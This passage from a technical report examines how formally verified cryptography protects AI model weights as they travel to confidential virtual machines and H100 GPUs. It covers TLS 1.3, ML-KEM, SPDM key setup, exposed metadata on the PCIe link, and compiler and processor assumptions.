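A confidential virtual machine usually loads an encrypted model over two connections, downloading the weight file over one and receiving the data key from the key management service over the other. Both normally use TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol. Engineers have proved parts of several TLS programs correct, but no widely used program has proofs for the whole protocol. Some of the algorithms are also in doubt, because US officials disclosed in December 2026 that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

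### Five parts of a TLS 1.3 transfer

Four parts of a TLS program carry out the handshake. The state machine tracks which message may come next, the key exchange produces a shared secret, and the certificate check authenticates the server. The key schedule uses HKDF to turn the secret and a hash of the handshake messages into encryption keys. The fifth part, record encryption, then splits the file into records of up to 16,384 bytes and encrypts each one.

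A faulty state machine can make the other four parts irrelevant. In 2015, the developers of miTLS, a research implementation, found that Java's TLS client let a server send a certificate and skip the rest of the handshake. The client then exchanged unencrypted data with a server that had never proved it held the certificate's private key.

| Part | Strongest verified code | Is it in use? |
|---|---|---|
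| State machine | s2n-tls, Amazon's TLS library | Yes, in AWS services |
| Key exchange | X25519 in HACL\*, Fiat-Crypto and s2n-bignum; ML-KEM in SymCrypt and, less completely, mlkem-native | X25519 widely; mlkem-native in AWS-LC |
| Certificate check | Verdict | No, it is experimental |
| Key schedule | HKDF in HACL\*; HMAC with SHA-384 in AWS-LC | The HMAC code is, across AWS |
| Record encryption | AES-GCM in EverCrypt; ChaCha20-Poly1305 in HACL\* | No known large adopter of the first; Firefox uses the second |

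Most servers would choose AES-GCM to send terabytes of weights, but AWS-LC's proof of AES-GCM does not cover TLS records, even on processors where it otherwise applies. The proof excludes additional authenticated data, which TLS 1.3 uses to authenticate each record's header. The proof also requires the length to be a multiple of 16 bytes, but TLS 1.3 adds a byte to mark the content type, so a full record contains 16,385 bytes.

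A large transfer uses the key schedule more than once. A 2 TB file fills about 122 million records, and the TLS 1.3 standard advises encrypting no more than 2^24.5 full records, about 24 million, under one AES-GCM key. A single connection therefore needs at least six keys, and HKDF derives each new one. The HKDF proof that AWS has since withdrawn was about 700 lines long and took less than four minutes to check. AWS still lists a proof of the HMAC function inside HKDF, but only with SHA-384, so the proof applies only if the owner selects a TLS cipher suite that uses that hash.

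### What the s2n-tls proofs cover

Amazon released s2n, now called s2n-tls, in 2015 as a TLS library simple enough to audit. *Proving Amazon's s2n correct* describes how Galois engineers used SAW to prove that the library's HMAC code and random number generator match Cryptol specifications. An attacker who could predict the generator's output could reproduce the secrets used in a key exchange. With help from Coq, the engineers reduced reasoning about 103 lines of HMAC code to reasoning about three lines of Cryptol. The proofs run again after every code change.

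In 2018, engineers from Galois and Amazon published another SAW proof, showing that s2n follows a handshake message order allowed by the standard. s2n did not support TLS 1.3 at the time, so an owner should check which versions the current proof scripts cover.

*Formal Verification of Cryptographic Software at AWS* (Chapman, Petcher and colleagues, 2024) names two other tools. The C Bounded Model Checker (CBMC) turns a C function into a logical formula and searches for any input that would make it misuse memory or overflow a number. SideTrail checks timing, and allows branches that depend on secrets if the total running time varies by no more than a small bound. It found three timing problems in s2n before the code reached AWS's services. However, its main target was s2n's defence against Lucky 13, an attack on an older kind of encryption that TLS 1.3 no longer allows.

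s2n-tls passes certificate chains to its cryptographic library. If that library is AWS-LC, unverified code decides whether the key management service is genuine. An owner who prefers QUIC could use s2n-quic, a Rust library built on s2n-tls. Its engineers use a tool called Kani to prove memory safety and some correctness properties, and combine these proofs with extensive testing.

Research projects aim to prove a stronger result, that an attacker who controls the network cannot break the connection. Project Everest wrote miTLS in F\* and proved such a result for TLS 1.3's record encryption, but does not appear to have finished a proof for the handshake. Bertie's developers translated its Rust code into models for ProVerif and other provers, and proved security properties of the handshake. Bertie's client still had the certificate flaw that Symbolic Software reported, in a step that a proof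 about the exchange of messages can easily assume is correct. Neither miTLS nor Bertie is widely used.

### Recorded traffic and later decryption

An attacker who can't decrypt a connection today can record it and try to decrypt it later, an attack called "harvest now, decrypt later". NSA (2026) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. Elliptic-curve key exchange is vulnerable because both sides send their public values unencrypted, and a large quantum computer could compute the shared secret from them. Forging a signature, by contrast, doesn't help an attacker decrypt a connection that has already ended.

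An attacker recording traffic gains more from the short connection to the key management service than from the transfer of the weights. If the attacker breaks the TLS encryption on a recorded weight file, the file is still encrypted with AES-256, which known quantum attacks do not seriously weaken. But anyone who recovers the data key from the key management connection can decrypt every copy of that file. Encrypting the data key to a public key from the attestation report, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose, doesn't help if the attacker can also break the public-key algorithm.

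It is uncertain how long stolen weights stay worth decrypting. A model's commercial value falls once rivals sell something as good or give it away, which probably takes one to three years at the recent pace of progress. Other uses last longer, since someone with an old model's weights could still remove its safeguards, study how the developer built it, or use it to prepare attacks on newer models derived from the same base.

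In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers, from several years away to the first half of 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Suppose a company stops using vulnerable key exchange in June 2027 and its weights keep their value for three years. If an attacker records weights sent over the last vulnerable connection, they will be worth decrypting until June 2030, so the company is safe only if nobody can break the old key exchange before then.

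### mlkem-native in AWS-LC

ML-KEM is the standard post-quantum replacement for elliptic-curve key exchange, and AWS-LC takes its ML-KEM code from mlkem-native. According to *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon*, C code handles the algorithm's overall logic and assembly routines handle the slowest steps. One of these steps is the number-theoretic transform (NTT), which speeds up polynomial multiplication.

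The code saves time by not reducing numbers modulo 3329 after every operation. It stores each number in a signed 16-bit word, which holds values up to 32,767, and reduces it only when a later step might overflow. Engineers have to track the largest possible value at every point, and tests rarely reach those values. They therefore give each C function a contract that states which memory it may use and how large its numbers can be. CBMC checks each function against its contract, assuming that the functions it calls meet theirs.

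For the Arm version of the NTT, a HOL Light theorem guarantees that inputs between −8,191 and 8,191 produce outputs that are correct modulo 3329 and lie between −23,594 and 23,594. C code could safely add one number from the input range to an output, since 23,594 + 8,191 = 31,785, but adding two could overflow. CBMC needs these bounds to detect such an overflow, but it cannot read HOL Light theorems, so the engineers copy the bounds into a CBMC contract by hand. A copying error could therefore leave an overflow that neither tool detects.

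The documentation of mlkem-native lists this risk. The C proofs cover only memory and type safety, so the developers rely on tests to check that the C code follows the standard and runs in constant time. Ho and colleagues proved that SymCrypt's code follows the standard. AWS-LC also replaces mlkem-native's SHA-3 code with its own, so the proofs about the original SHA-3 code do not automatically apply to the replacement.

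Switching to mlkem-native roughly doubled the speed of ML-KEM in AWS-LC. Amazon compared it with the C reference code in an earlier release, using ML-KEM-768, the middle of three sizes. The rate of encapsulation, the step that creates a shared secret and encrypts it for the other side, rose from 30,623 to 61,233 operations per second on an Intel server and from 28,482 to 66,874 on Amazon's Graviton3. Kostic (2026), in *Deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale*, reports speedups of 2.08 to 2.78 times on Graviton and 1.5 to 2.0 times on x86 processors. The code also reaches users outside AWS, because rustls, a popular TLS library written in Rust, uses AWS-LC by default.

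### Correct code for a breakable algorithm

If someone found a fast attack on ML-KEM, all these proofs would still hold, but the verified code would correctly implement a broken algorithm.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking problems on structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which makes cryptography faster and keys smaller, and the new algorithm exploits it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as

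    n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components and poly(k) is a factor that grows with k. For fixed k, this grows much more slowly with n than an exponential. As an illustration, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log₂ n) from 2^64 to 2^81, but raises 2^(n/2) from 2^128 to 2^256.

ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gets stronger by increasing k, so this slower growth does not make the standard easier to break. CIRG calculates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for this attack to break the smallest version of ML-KEM, and the best earlier attacks need vastly less computation. CIRG expects improvements to the attack but recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, at the highest security level each application can support. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan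 (2026) advised existing ML-KEM users to change nothing, because a mistake in a rushed change posed a greater risk than the attack. On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

### The warning about older algorithms

On 2 December, NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography already in use. The government saw no immediate and widespread threat but called for rapid upgrades. Anthropic and OpenAI later confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither the companies nor the government named the algorithms.

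Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. NSA had told operators to search their systems for these curves while still accepting P-384 and RSA as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports security expert Bruce Schneier's claim that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken. Cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people, however. This is thin evidence, but Hurst points out that the remedy is the same whoever is right.

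If Valsorda is right, some of the best-verified code on the path, including the X25519 routines, implements weakened algorithms. Attestation would also be weaker, because Intel's hardware signs TDX quotes with P-256. An attacker who could forge these signatures could pass off any machine as a genuine confidential virtual machine. NSA warns that algorithms built into hardware may be hard to update.

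NIST also urged organisations to transition faster, and Soghoian reports that it will soon set an earlier schedule for retiring vulnerable algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies have until 2030 to change key exchange on their most important systems and until 2031 to change signatures. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as recommending a "measured approach" for most users.

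### What a replacement costs

Each new algorithm needs its own specification, code and proofs. Moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 should take little work, because both use n = 256 and the modulus 3329, so the same NTT theorem covers both. ML-DSA is similar but uses 32-bit words instead of 16-bit ones. Kostic and Chapman count 193 CBMC proofs and 27 HOL Light proofs for it. They adapted the ML-KEM proofs with help from an AI model, which took two weeks for the NTT and its inverse and one week for the rejection sampling routine. The ML-KEM proof of rejection sampling has 2,800 lines for 150 lines of code.

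An algorithm based on different mathematics would have no such example to follow. AWS's withdrawn proofs about P-384 keys and parameters came to about 22,400 lines. CIRG nevertheless wants NIST to standardise more varied algorithms, so that one discovery cannot break them all. FrodoKEM, in which Ho and colleagues found the faulty comparison, is a possible alternative because it uses unstructured lattices, which the new attack does not affect. Its public keys are roughly 10 to 22 kilobytes, which is negligible for sending one data key.

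An owner might therefore have to choose between verified code for a weakened algorithm and unverified code for a sound one. The sound algorithm is usually better, because a mathematical attack can expose every recorded connection, while many bugs affect only rare inputs or make connections fail.

### Hybrid key exchange and pre-shared keys

Hybrid key exchange reduces the need to choose. The most widely available version, X25519MLKEM768, runs X25519 and ML-KEM-768 in one handshake and feeds both 32-byte secrets into the key schedule, so an attacker has to break both. X25519 protects the connection if someone breaks ML-KEM or if the newer ML-KEM code has bugs like those in libcrux. Valsorda notes that NSA now permits this hybrid, contrary to its earlier advice. If X25519 fails, however, the connection depends almost entirely on ML-KEM. Drafts of the hybrid standard also included a combination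 of P-384 and ML-KEM-1024, which would fit both CIRG's advice and NSA's list.

The code that joins the two secrets is short, but it also needs a proof. If a library mistakenly passed 32 zero bytes in place of the ML-KEM secret, two machines running that library would still connect, but without post-quantum protection. A proof that the key schedule receives both secrets would rule out this bug.

Two fixed sites under one owner can avoid public-key cryptography. Staff generate a random 256-bit key and carry it to both sites in hardware security modules, and TLS 1.3 accepts this pre-shared key as an input to its key schedule. If the connection uses only this key, it needs no certificates or key exchange, which leaves less code to verify. But anyone who later stole the key could decrypt every recorded connection that relied on it alone. TLS 1.3 can also combine the key with an ordinary key exchange,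 so that a thief would have to break the exchange too.

Envelope encryption is a similar option. If the key management services at both sites hold the same key-encryption key, AES protects the wrapped data key over any network.

Pre-shared keys suit a small number of fixed sites. Ten sites that all exchange weights would need 45 keys, one for each pair. Pre-shared keys do not suit a newly started confidential virtual machine, which shares no secret with the key service until it has passed attestation. The machine has to receive its first key through public-key cryptography, so an owner needs ML-KEM most for this short connection.

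## What protects weights on the link between CPU and GPU?

Once a confidential virtual machine has the data key, it can decrypt the weight file into the CPU's memory, but the model runs on the GPU. To get there, the weights must cross PCIe, the connection between a server's processor and its other devices, where the untrusted host can read and alter traffic. On NVIDIA's H100, software in the virtual machine therefore encrypts the weights again under different keys. Nobody appears to have published a proof about this software, and the part that handles weights is closed source.

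### A shard's route into the GPU

Operators split large models into shards, one for each GPU. Suppose a shard is 70 GB, which fits in an H100's 80 GB of memory. It probably travels as follows:

1. The virtual machine decrypts the shard into its private memory, which the CPU encrypts with a key unique to that machine.
2. The GPU cannot read private memory. The driver for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs, encrypts the shard again under a session key that it shares with the GPU.
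3. The CUDA driver puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all read.
4. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext over PCIe. It checks the authentication tag and decrypts the weights into a protected region of GPU memory.

The storage cipher finishes its work at step 1, so a proof about that cipher does not cover step 2.

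Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University could confirm only part of this route. They replaced the OpenSSL library with a modified copy that recorded every call. The recorded calls showed the CUDA driver using the copy engines' session keys, which it had obtained from NVIDIA's kernel driver. They inferred the remaining steps from how CUDA normally moves data and what confidential mode has to protect.

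The second encryption therefore appears to rely on OpenSSL. The Project Everest and AWS proofs of related AES-GCM code do not cover it, because the OpenSSL library in a virtual machine is a different binary.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the accelerator receives the data key directly, which would make the second encryption unnecessary. The H100 cannot use this design because its confidential mode works only alongside a confidential virtual machine.

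Normally, a host can also read a GPU's memory and control registers directly, through windows in its own address space. Confidential mode blocks most of this access with a firewall. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4,194,304 positions in the 16 MB register window. The share of positions that returned a non-zero value other than an error code fell from 7.94 per cent without confidential mode to 0.02 per cent (1,042 positions) with it. NVIDIA does not document what most registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exposed ones matter.

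### How the driver and the GPU agree on keys

The session keys come from the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that lets a host authenticate a device and establish keys with it. The kernel driver in the virtual machine starts the protocol, and the GPU's system processor, a small controller that manages the GPU, responds. The two agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms, and the GPU sends its certificates. A key exchange then gives both sides a shared master secret.

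NVIDIA supports confidential computing only with the open version of its kernel driver, so anyone can read the code. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a source file with copyright dates from 2022 to 2024, shows that the driver uses libspdm, an open-source SPDM library. The driver permits one session at a time, requires a fresh key exchange for each, and forbids sessions based on pre-shared keys. It can export the master secret only once, and then erases it from the SPDM session's memory.

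The file also replaces libspdm's certificate check with a function that always reports success. According to a comment in the file, a separate verifier is responsible for the check. The driver can therefore agree keys with a device before anyone has established that it is a genuine NVIDIA GPU. The verifier must establish this afterwards, using the certificates and the attestation report, and the virtual machine should not send any weights until the verifier has finished.

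This division of work is reasonable, but it makes a proof harder because the proof must cover the verifier as well as the driver. During the key exchange, the GPU proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. The session is secure only if the verifier checks the same certificate that the driver relied on. If the verifier checked another GPU's certificate, an attacker might be able to relay a genuine report, as in the attacks on attested TLS.

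libspdm leaves the mathematics to the Linux kernel's cryptographic code. Red Hat's *Confidential GPU support in RHEL 9.6*, a request to support the H100 on an older kernel, describes what happens when that code is missing. The driver found only placeholder functions and refused to start a session, which was the safe response. An NVIDIA engineer told Red Hat that the kernel's `ecdh_generic` and `ecdsa_generic` modules are essential. These implement elliptic-curve key exchange and signatures in ordinary code. The kernel's verified Curve25519 routine is separate and probably plays no part in the handshake.

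Both sides then derive 44 keys from the master secret:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| System processor | 6 | Two for commands and replies, two for memory transfers, two for reports of memory faults |
| Secure processor, which checks commands and erases memory | 6 | One encryption key and one authentication key each for applications, kernel drivers and memory erasure |
| Copy engines | 32 | Eight engines, each with separate keys for the two directions and for applications and kernel drivers |

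A weight shard needs one of the 32 copy-engine keys, the one an application uses to send data to the GPU through a particular engine.

Even with separate keys, the host could save an encrypted piece of the shard and send it again later. The copy engines use counters to prevent this. An application or driver communicates with an engine through a channel, and both ends of the channel keep a count for each direction, which they use as the nonce. Suppose the count is 41 when the CUDA driver encrypts a piece. After the GPU decrypts it, both ends move to 42. If the host then puts the old ciphertext back in the staging buffer, the GPU tries to decrypt it with 42, the tag does not match, and the GPU rejects it. Swapping two pieces or leaving one out fails for the same reason.

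All the channels on one copy engine share the same keys, but each has its own counts. NVIDIA must therefore ensure that different channels never use the same nonce, to avoid the kind of reuse that occurred in hpke-rs. Gu and colleagues do not explain how it does so.

The kernel driver manages these session keys. According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the GPU's attestation does not check this driver directly. The owner has to check it through the CPU's attestation report, which must cover the driver as part of the virtual machine's image. Otherwise, a modified driver could copy the keys while the GPU's attestation still passed.

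### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues tested confidential mode on a server with two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, passing one GPU at a time to a confidential virtual machine. They added logging to NVIDIA's open kernel drivers, read the shared memory from the host's side as an attacker would, and used two driver versions, 550 and 570. They identified six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU:

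| Path | What it carries | What the host can learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the system processor | Instructions from the kernel driver, and replies | Headers and queue positions are in plaintext; changing them could repeat, reorder or skip commands |
| Transfers through the system processor | Small blocks of driver data | Timing gives away the approximate size |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | The host can tell when a fault occurs |
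| Unified memory | Page copies and changes to the GPU's page tables | Queue positions and completion signals are exposed on the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory erasure | Commands to wipe freed GPU memory | The commands are readable, and the host can alter the signals that report completion |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, outputs and GPU programs | Unknown |

None of these findings exposes the weights. On the first path, for example, the driver encrypts the contents of each command, so the host can follow the GPU's activity from the surrounding information but cannot read the data. Earlier researchers reconstructed neural networks by monitoring unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic, and encryption makes this considerably harder.

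The timing result comes from all 4,394 transfers that passed through the system processor during one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because issuing the command took most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. This difference reveals little new about a weight file, whose approximate size the storage provider already knows. It could matter more for an operation whose size depends on a user's prompt.

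The unprotected completion signals are a greater concern. When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends erasure commands to the secure processor with an authentication tag, so the host cannot change what they do. The secure processor can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, and its reply, a number in shared memory called a semaphore, has no protection. A host that changed this number might cause the driver to treat an erasure as finished before it was. The setup channel for unified memory has the same weakness, though there too the secure processor should reject any altered command.

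Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the remaining headers and queue positions, and either making transfers take constant time or adding random delays. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team but mention no response in their paper. They did observe one improvement in the latest driver, which reserves two keys for erasure commands, whereas older drivers authenticated those commands with a key they also used elsewhere. The latest driver does not yet use one of the two, an encryption key, so NVIDIA may plan to encrypt the commands later.

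Gu and colleagues could not assess the CUDA path, which matters most to a model's owner. They saw which keys the CUDA driver collected and when it called OpenSSL, but not how it chose nonces, what it left unencrypted in the staging buffer, or what it did when an authentication tag failed to match. The flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs were in the same kind of code, which connects a cipher to the program that uses it.

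### Proofs about SPDM and proofs about SPDM code

Researchers have analysed the SPDM protocol, and engineers have verified some code that implements it. These results concern different versions of the standard, and neither covers the software on an H100.

Cremers, Dax and Naska built the first formal models of SPDM 1.2.1's three modes in *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023). SPDM takes ideas from TLS 1.3, but proofs about TLS do not carry over because SPDM has its own message sequences and way of recording the conversation so far. Like the ProVerif analysis of attested TLS, such models assume that each side follows the protocol correctly, including any certificate check. On an H100, that assumption has to hold for the driver and the verifier together.

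The verified code comes from NVIDIA. AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) describes how the two companies implemented part of SPDM 1.1 for the device's side of the exchange. They wrote about 3,000 lines describing the messages and their allowed order. AdaCore's tool RecordFlux turned these into 135,000 lines of SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proofs.

AdaCore illustrates the method with a simple message whose first byte is a tag. If the tag is 1, a length and that many bytes of data follow. If it is 3, nothing follows. A buggy program might try to read a length after a tag of 3 and interpret whatever was next in memory. The RecordFlux description specifies which fields exist under which conditions, and the SPARK tools prove that the program never reads an absent field. SPDM has many messages of this type.

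The tools proved that the whole implementation is free of buffer overflows, numeric overflows and null-pointer crashes. They also proved some functional properties of the most critical components. These are strong guarantees against a host that sends malformed messages, but they don't prove full functional correctness. The compiled code took up less than 35 KB on a RISC-V processor, which is small enough for firmware.

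AdaCore wrote that NVIDIA would put the library into the firmware of its microcontrollers and microprocessors, but did not name a product. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), an account of a talk by two NVIDIA engineers, reports that each NVIDIA chipset contains 10 to 40 RISC-V controllers and that the company uses SPARK for selected firmware. The H100's system and secure processors are RISC-V controllers, so they may run some of this verified code. The account does not specify which modules NVIDIA has verified.

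Verified SPARK modules can also call routines written in ordinary C or assembly. SPARK then proves that the caller meets the routine's preconditions, but NVIDIA has to test whether the routine returns what it should. A single firmware image may therefore contain both verified and unverified code.

The CPU side has less formal verification. libspdm is ordinary C code, and the NVIDIA driver wraps it in more C. *lib*, Francis's proposed set of changes to the Linux kernel, includes a new SPDM implementation in Rust, partly because the kernel must treat everything a device sends as potentially malicious. Rust prevents most memory errors, but the proposal does not appear to include proofs of correctness.

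### Encryption in the hardware

A newer approach, Trusted I/O, would move the second encryption from software into hardware. The GPU would read the virtual machine's private memory directly, and circuits at both ends of the PCIe link would encrypt everything that crossed it. Transferring a shard would then require no session key in the CUDA driver, no call to OpenSSL and no staging buffer. Programmers would also no longer have to choose which data to protect, a choice that has left headers and semaphores exposed.

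Trusted I/O combines three standards. SPDM authenticates the device and sets up the keys. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe traffic, both commands and data. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls when a device may join or leave a confidential virtual machine. The processor must also support the scheme, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO.

In return, the owner has to trust different components. A security manager on the CPU's side and another inside the GPU handle the keys and enforce the rules. The virtual machine also relies on the IOMMU, a part of the processor that controls which memory each device can reach, to keep other devices out. Trusted I/O also lets compromised GPU firmware read and change any private memory that the virtual machine has opened to the GPU, which might include the data key. With a staging buffer, the firmware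 would receive only what the software sends it.

Unlike a software library, a circuit is hard for researchers to inspect or replace. Trusted I/O therefore reduces the amount of trusted software but leaves more for chip makers to verify. That could still be a good tradeoff, since an encryption circuit does one fixed job and RAND already asks for formal verification of critical hardware at SL5.

The change is not complete. According to Gu and colleagues, version 590 of NVIDIA's kernel driver still used encrypted staging buffers on both Hopper (the H100's generation) and its successor, Blackwell. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for device authentication and PCIe link encryption, with more planned for later versions.

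Models too large for one GPU also need protection on the links between GPUs. In an eight-GPU H100 server, the GPUs exchange data over separate connections called NVLinks, through switches that join all eight. NVIDIA's early confidential-computing software supported only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, supports several, but for speed it encrypts only the PCIe traffic, not the NVLink traffic. Someone who tapped the NVLinks inside the server could read whatever crossed them, including any weights that one GPU copied to another.

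NVIDIA was expected to introduce NVLink encryption with Blackwell. If software had to protect transfers between GPUs instead, each pair of GPUs would need its own keys, and eight GPUs form 28 pairs. The sending GPU would encrypt the data into a small unprotected area of its memory, and the receiving GPU would copy it from there and decrypt it.

### What the second encryption costs

The speed of AES-GCM gives a rough lower limit on the time the second encryption adds. In the 2019 tests, OpenSSL and EverCrypt both processed at least 3.6 GB per second on one core, so encrypting a 70 GB shard would take up to about 19 seconds. Eight cores could prepare eight shards in about the same time. Copying data through the staging buffer takes extra time, but the total would be negligible for a server that loads a model once and runs it for weeks.

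The encryption overhead matters more when a server moves data to and from the GPU while answering requests. If the GPU runs short of memory, for example, the server may move part of a conversation's stored state to the CPU and fetch it back later, and the software has to encrypt and decrypt it each time. Hardware encryption would help most with this kind of work.

In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) describe a system that produces signed evidence about how someone trained or used a model. On an H100 with Intel TDX, it added less than 11 per cent to the time of common operations compared with confidential computing on the same machine, so the figure excludes the overhead of encrypting the link. They also used Tamarin, a protocol prover, to check how the system exchanges its evidence, but their proof assumes that the H100 works as NVIDIA describes.

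### What a verified replacement would need from NVIDIA

Gu and colleagues got the CUDA driver to use their modified copy of OpenSSL, so an owner should also be able to supply one that passes AES-GCM calls to EverCrypt's verified code, without NVIDIA's help. Someone would have to verify that this extra glue code handled errors and buffers correctly. The CUDA driver would still set the nonces and control what happens when a tag check fails.

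To go further, researchers would need NVIDIA to open-source the part of the CUDA driver that moves data, or to publish an exact specification of it. The specification would have to cover how the driver forms nonces, how it divides data into pieces, and which commands it encrypts or authenticates. Researchers could then write a small verified program that only loads weights into the GPU. It would have to satisfy at least three conditions: no nonce is used twice with the same key, no plaintext weights enter the staging buffer, and loading succeeds only if every piece arrives in its proper place.

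The kernel driver is easier to start on because its source is public. Its SPDM code would need a verified implementation of the host's side of the protocol, but AdaCore and NVIDIA built only the device's side. A proof would also have to connect the driver to the verifier that checks the GPU's certificates. But the driver is part of a large kernel, and a fault elsewhere in it could expose the session keys.

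Only NVIDIA can replace the firmware on the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that a security processor starts from fixed code in the chip and authenticates the next piece of firmware before running it. That firmware then verifies and loads the program for the system processor. This prevents a malicious host from installing its own firmware, but also prevents an owner from installing a formally verified version.

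NVIDIA would therefore have to verify the firmware, or let outsiders do so, and publish the proofs with hashes of the firmware they cover. A key service could then release a data key only if the measurements in the GPU's attestation report match those hashes.

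## What do the proofs assume about compilers, processors and isolation?

Even if NVIDIA verified its GPU firmware, every proof along the path would still depend on a compiler, a processor, a source of random numbers, and isolation that keeps other programs out of memory. Developers can remove the dependence on the compiler for short routines. Isolation is the weakest assumption. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke the protection around confidential virtual machines, once with a device that cost less than 50 euros.

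### How compilers undo constant-time code

Programmers make code constant-time by replacing branches with arithmetic. Suppose a program needs the value a if a secret bit s is 1, and b if it is 0. It can compute

    m = 0 − s
    r = (a AND m) OR (b AND NOT m)

When s is 1, m wraps around to all ones, so r equals a. When s is 0, m is 0, so r equals b. The processor runs the same instructions in both cases.

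An ordinary compiler must preserve the value of r, but not how the program computes it. Its optimiser may simplify the two lines to "a if s is 1, otherwise b" and produce a test of s followed by a jump. The program still returns the right answer, so a proof of functional correctness still holds, but the running time now depends on the secret. A new compiler version or a different setting can introduce such a leak even if the source code stays the same. Bhargavan describes this as a systematic problem for cryptographic libraries, whose developers try to limit it through careful coding.

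Proofs about machine code do not depend on a compiler. By October 2025, AWS had proved that assembly routines in AWS-LC were constant-time and memory-safe, including elliptic-curve multiplication, the arithmetic for RSA and the Arm code for ML-KEM. These proofs do not cover the C code that calls the routines. That code also handles keys and still goes through a compiler.

Jasmin, a programming language for cryptography, offers loops and named variables but lets the programmer choose registers and instructions almost as in assembly. Its compiler has a machine-checked proof that the assembly it produces computes the same thing as the source, and researchers have also proved that constant-time source stays constant-time when compiled. Programmers can therefore check for leaks in the source, which is easier to read than the assembly, but they have to rewrite existing code in Jasmin first.

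CompCert, the verified C compiler, accepts existing C code. Its standard theorem guarantees only that the compiled program gives the same results as the source, so it would permit the jump in the example above. Researchers have built a version of CompCert that provably preserves constant-time behaviour, but few projects accept the slower code that CompCert produces.

Developers can also test the compiled program. Some tools mark secrets in memory and report every branch or address that depends on them. Others time many runs with different secrets and check for statistical differences in the timings. These tests work with any compiler but cover only the paths they run. AWS points out that constant-time code is easy to cover line by line, because the same instructions run whatever the secret. Testing is therefore better at finding a branch that depends on a secret than a wrong result for a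 rare input. Cryspen plans to work with researchers on analysing libcrux's compiled code. Bhargavan asks users who are especially worried about side channels to contact the company before using the library.

An owner of weights could reasonably rely on machine-code proofs for the short routines that use long-lived keys, and on tests of the compiled binary for the code around them.

### What processor models leave out

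A machine-code proof is only as reliable as its model of the processor. AWS's random tests against real chips find common errors in the model quickly but can miss rare ones. Suppose a model handled addition wrongly only when the sum wrapped round to zero. Two random 64-bit numbers do this once in 2^64 attempts on average, so a machine running a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years on average to find the error. Testers can add special values such as 0 and the largest possible number, but they may not think of every value that triggers an error.

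Some faults appear only when the host is hostile, so ordinary tests would not reveal them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists several in AMD processors. CacheWarp uses a faulty instruction to roll back part of a virtual machine's state. EntrySign exploits weak cryptography in the update mechanism for microcode, the internal program that determines how some instructions behave. An attacker who loads altered microcode can change what an instruction does, so a theorem about the original instruction no longer applies. AMD has fixed these flaws with updates that raise the version numbers in attestation reports, so a key service can refuse machines that lack the updates.

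The models also omit speculative execution. To save time, a processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts running the instructions on that path. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its caches. A typical constant-time proof does not cover the instructions run after a wrong prediction.

The proofs also leave out power use, which attackers can exploit together with speculative execution. AMD describes an attack called PowerHooK, in which a hostile host makes the processor speculatively repeat a victim's code until small differences in power use become measurable. The researchers recovered bytes of AES keys. AMD considers this a new way to exploit known weaknesses and notes that SEV-SNP can block the host's access to the power readings. An owner would have to make sure this option is on.

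Cloud providers can reduce side channels by separating customers. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, customers' virtual machines never share a core's threads or its L1 and L2 caches. This separation protects a model from other customers, but not from a hostile host. Asad and colleagues note that a hypervisor controls when interrupts reach a confidential virtual machine and can observe the timing of its operations.

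Finally, the proofs assume that the processor never skips or corrupts an instruction. Shen and Qin describe earlier research in which disturbing the supply voltage made AMD's secure processor, the small controller that manages confidential virtual machines, accept firmware without a valid signature. A formally verified signature check could fail in the same way.

### Where the random numbers come from

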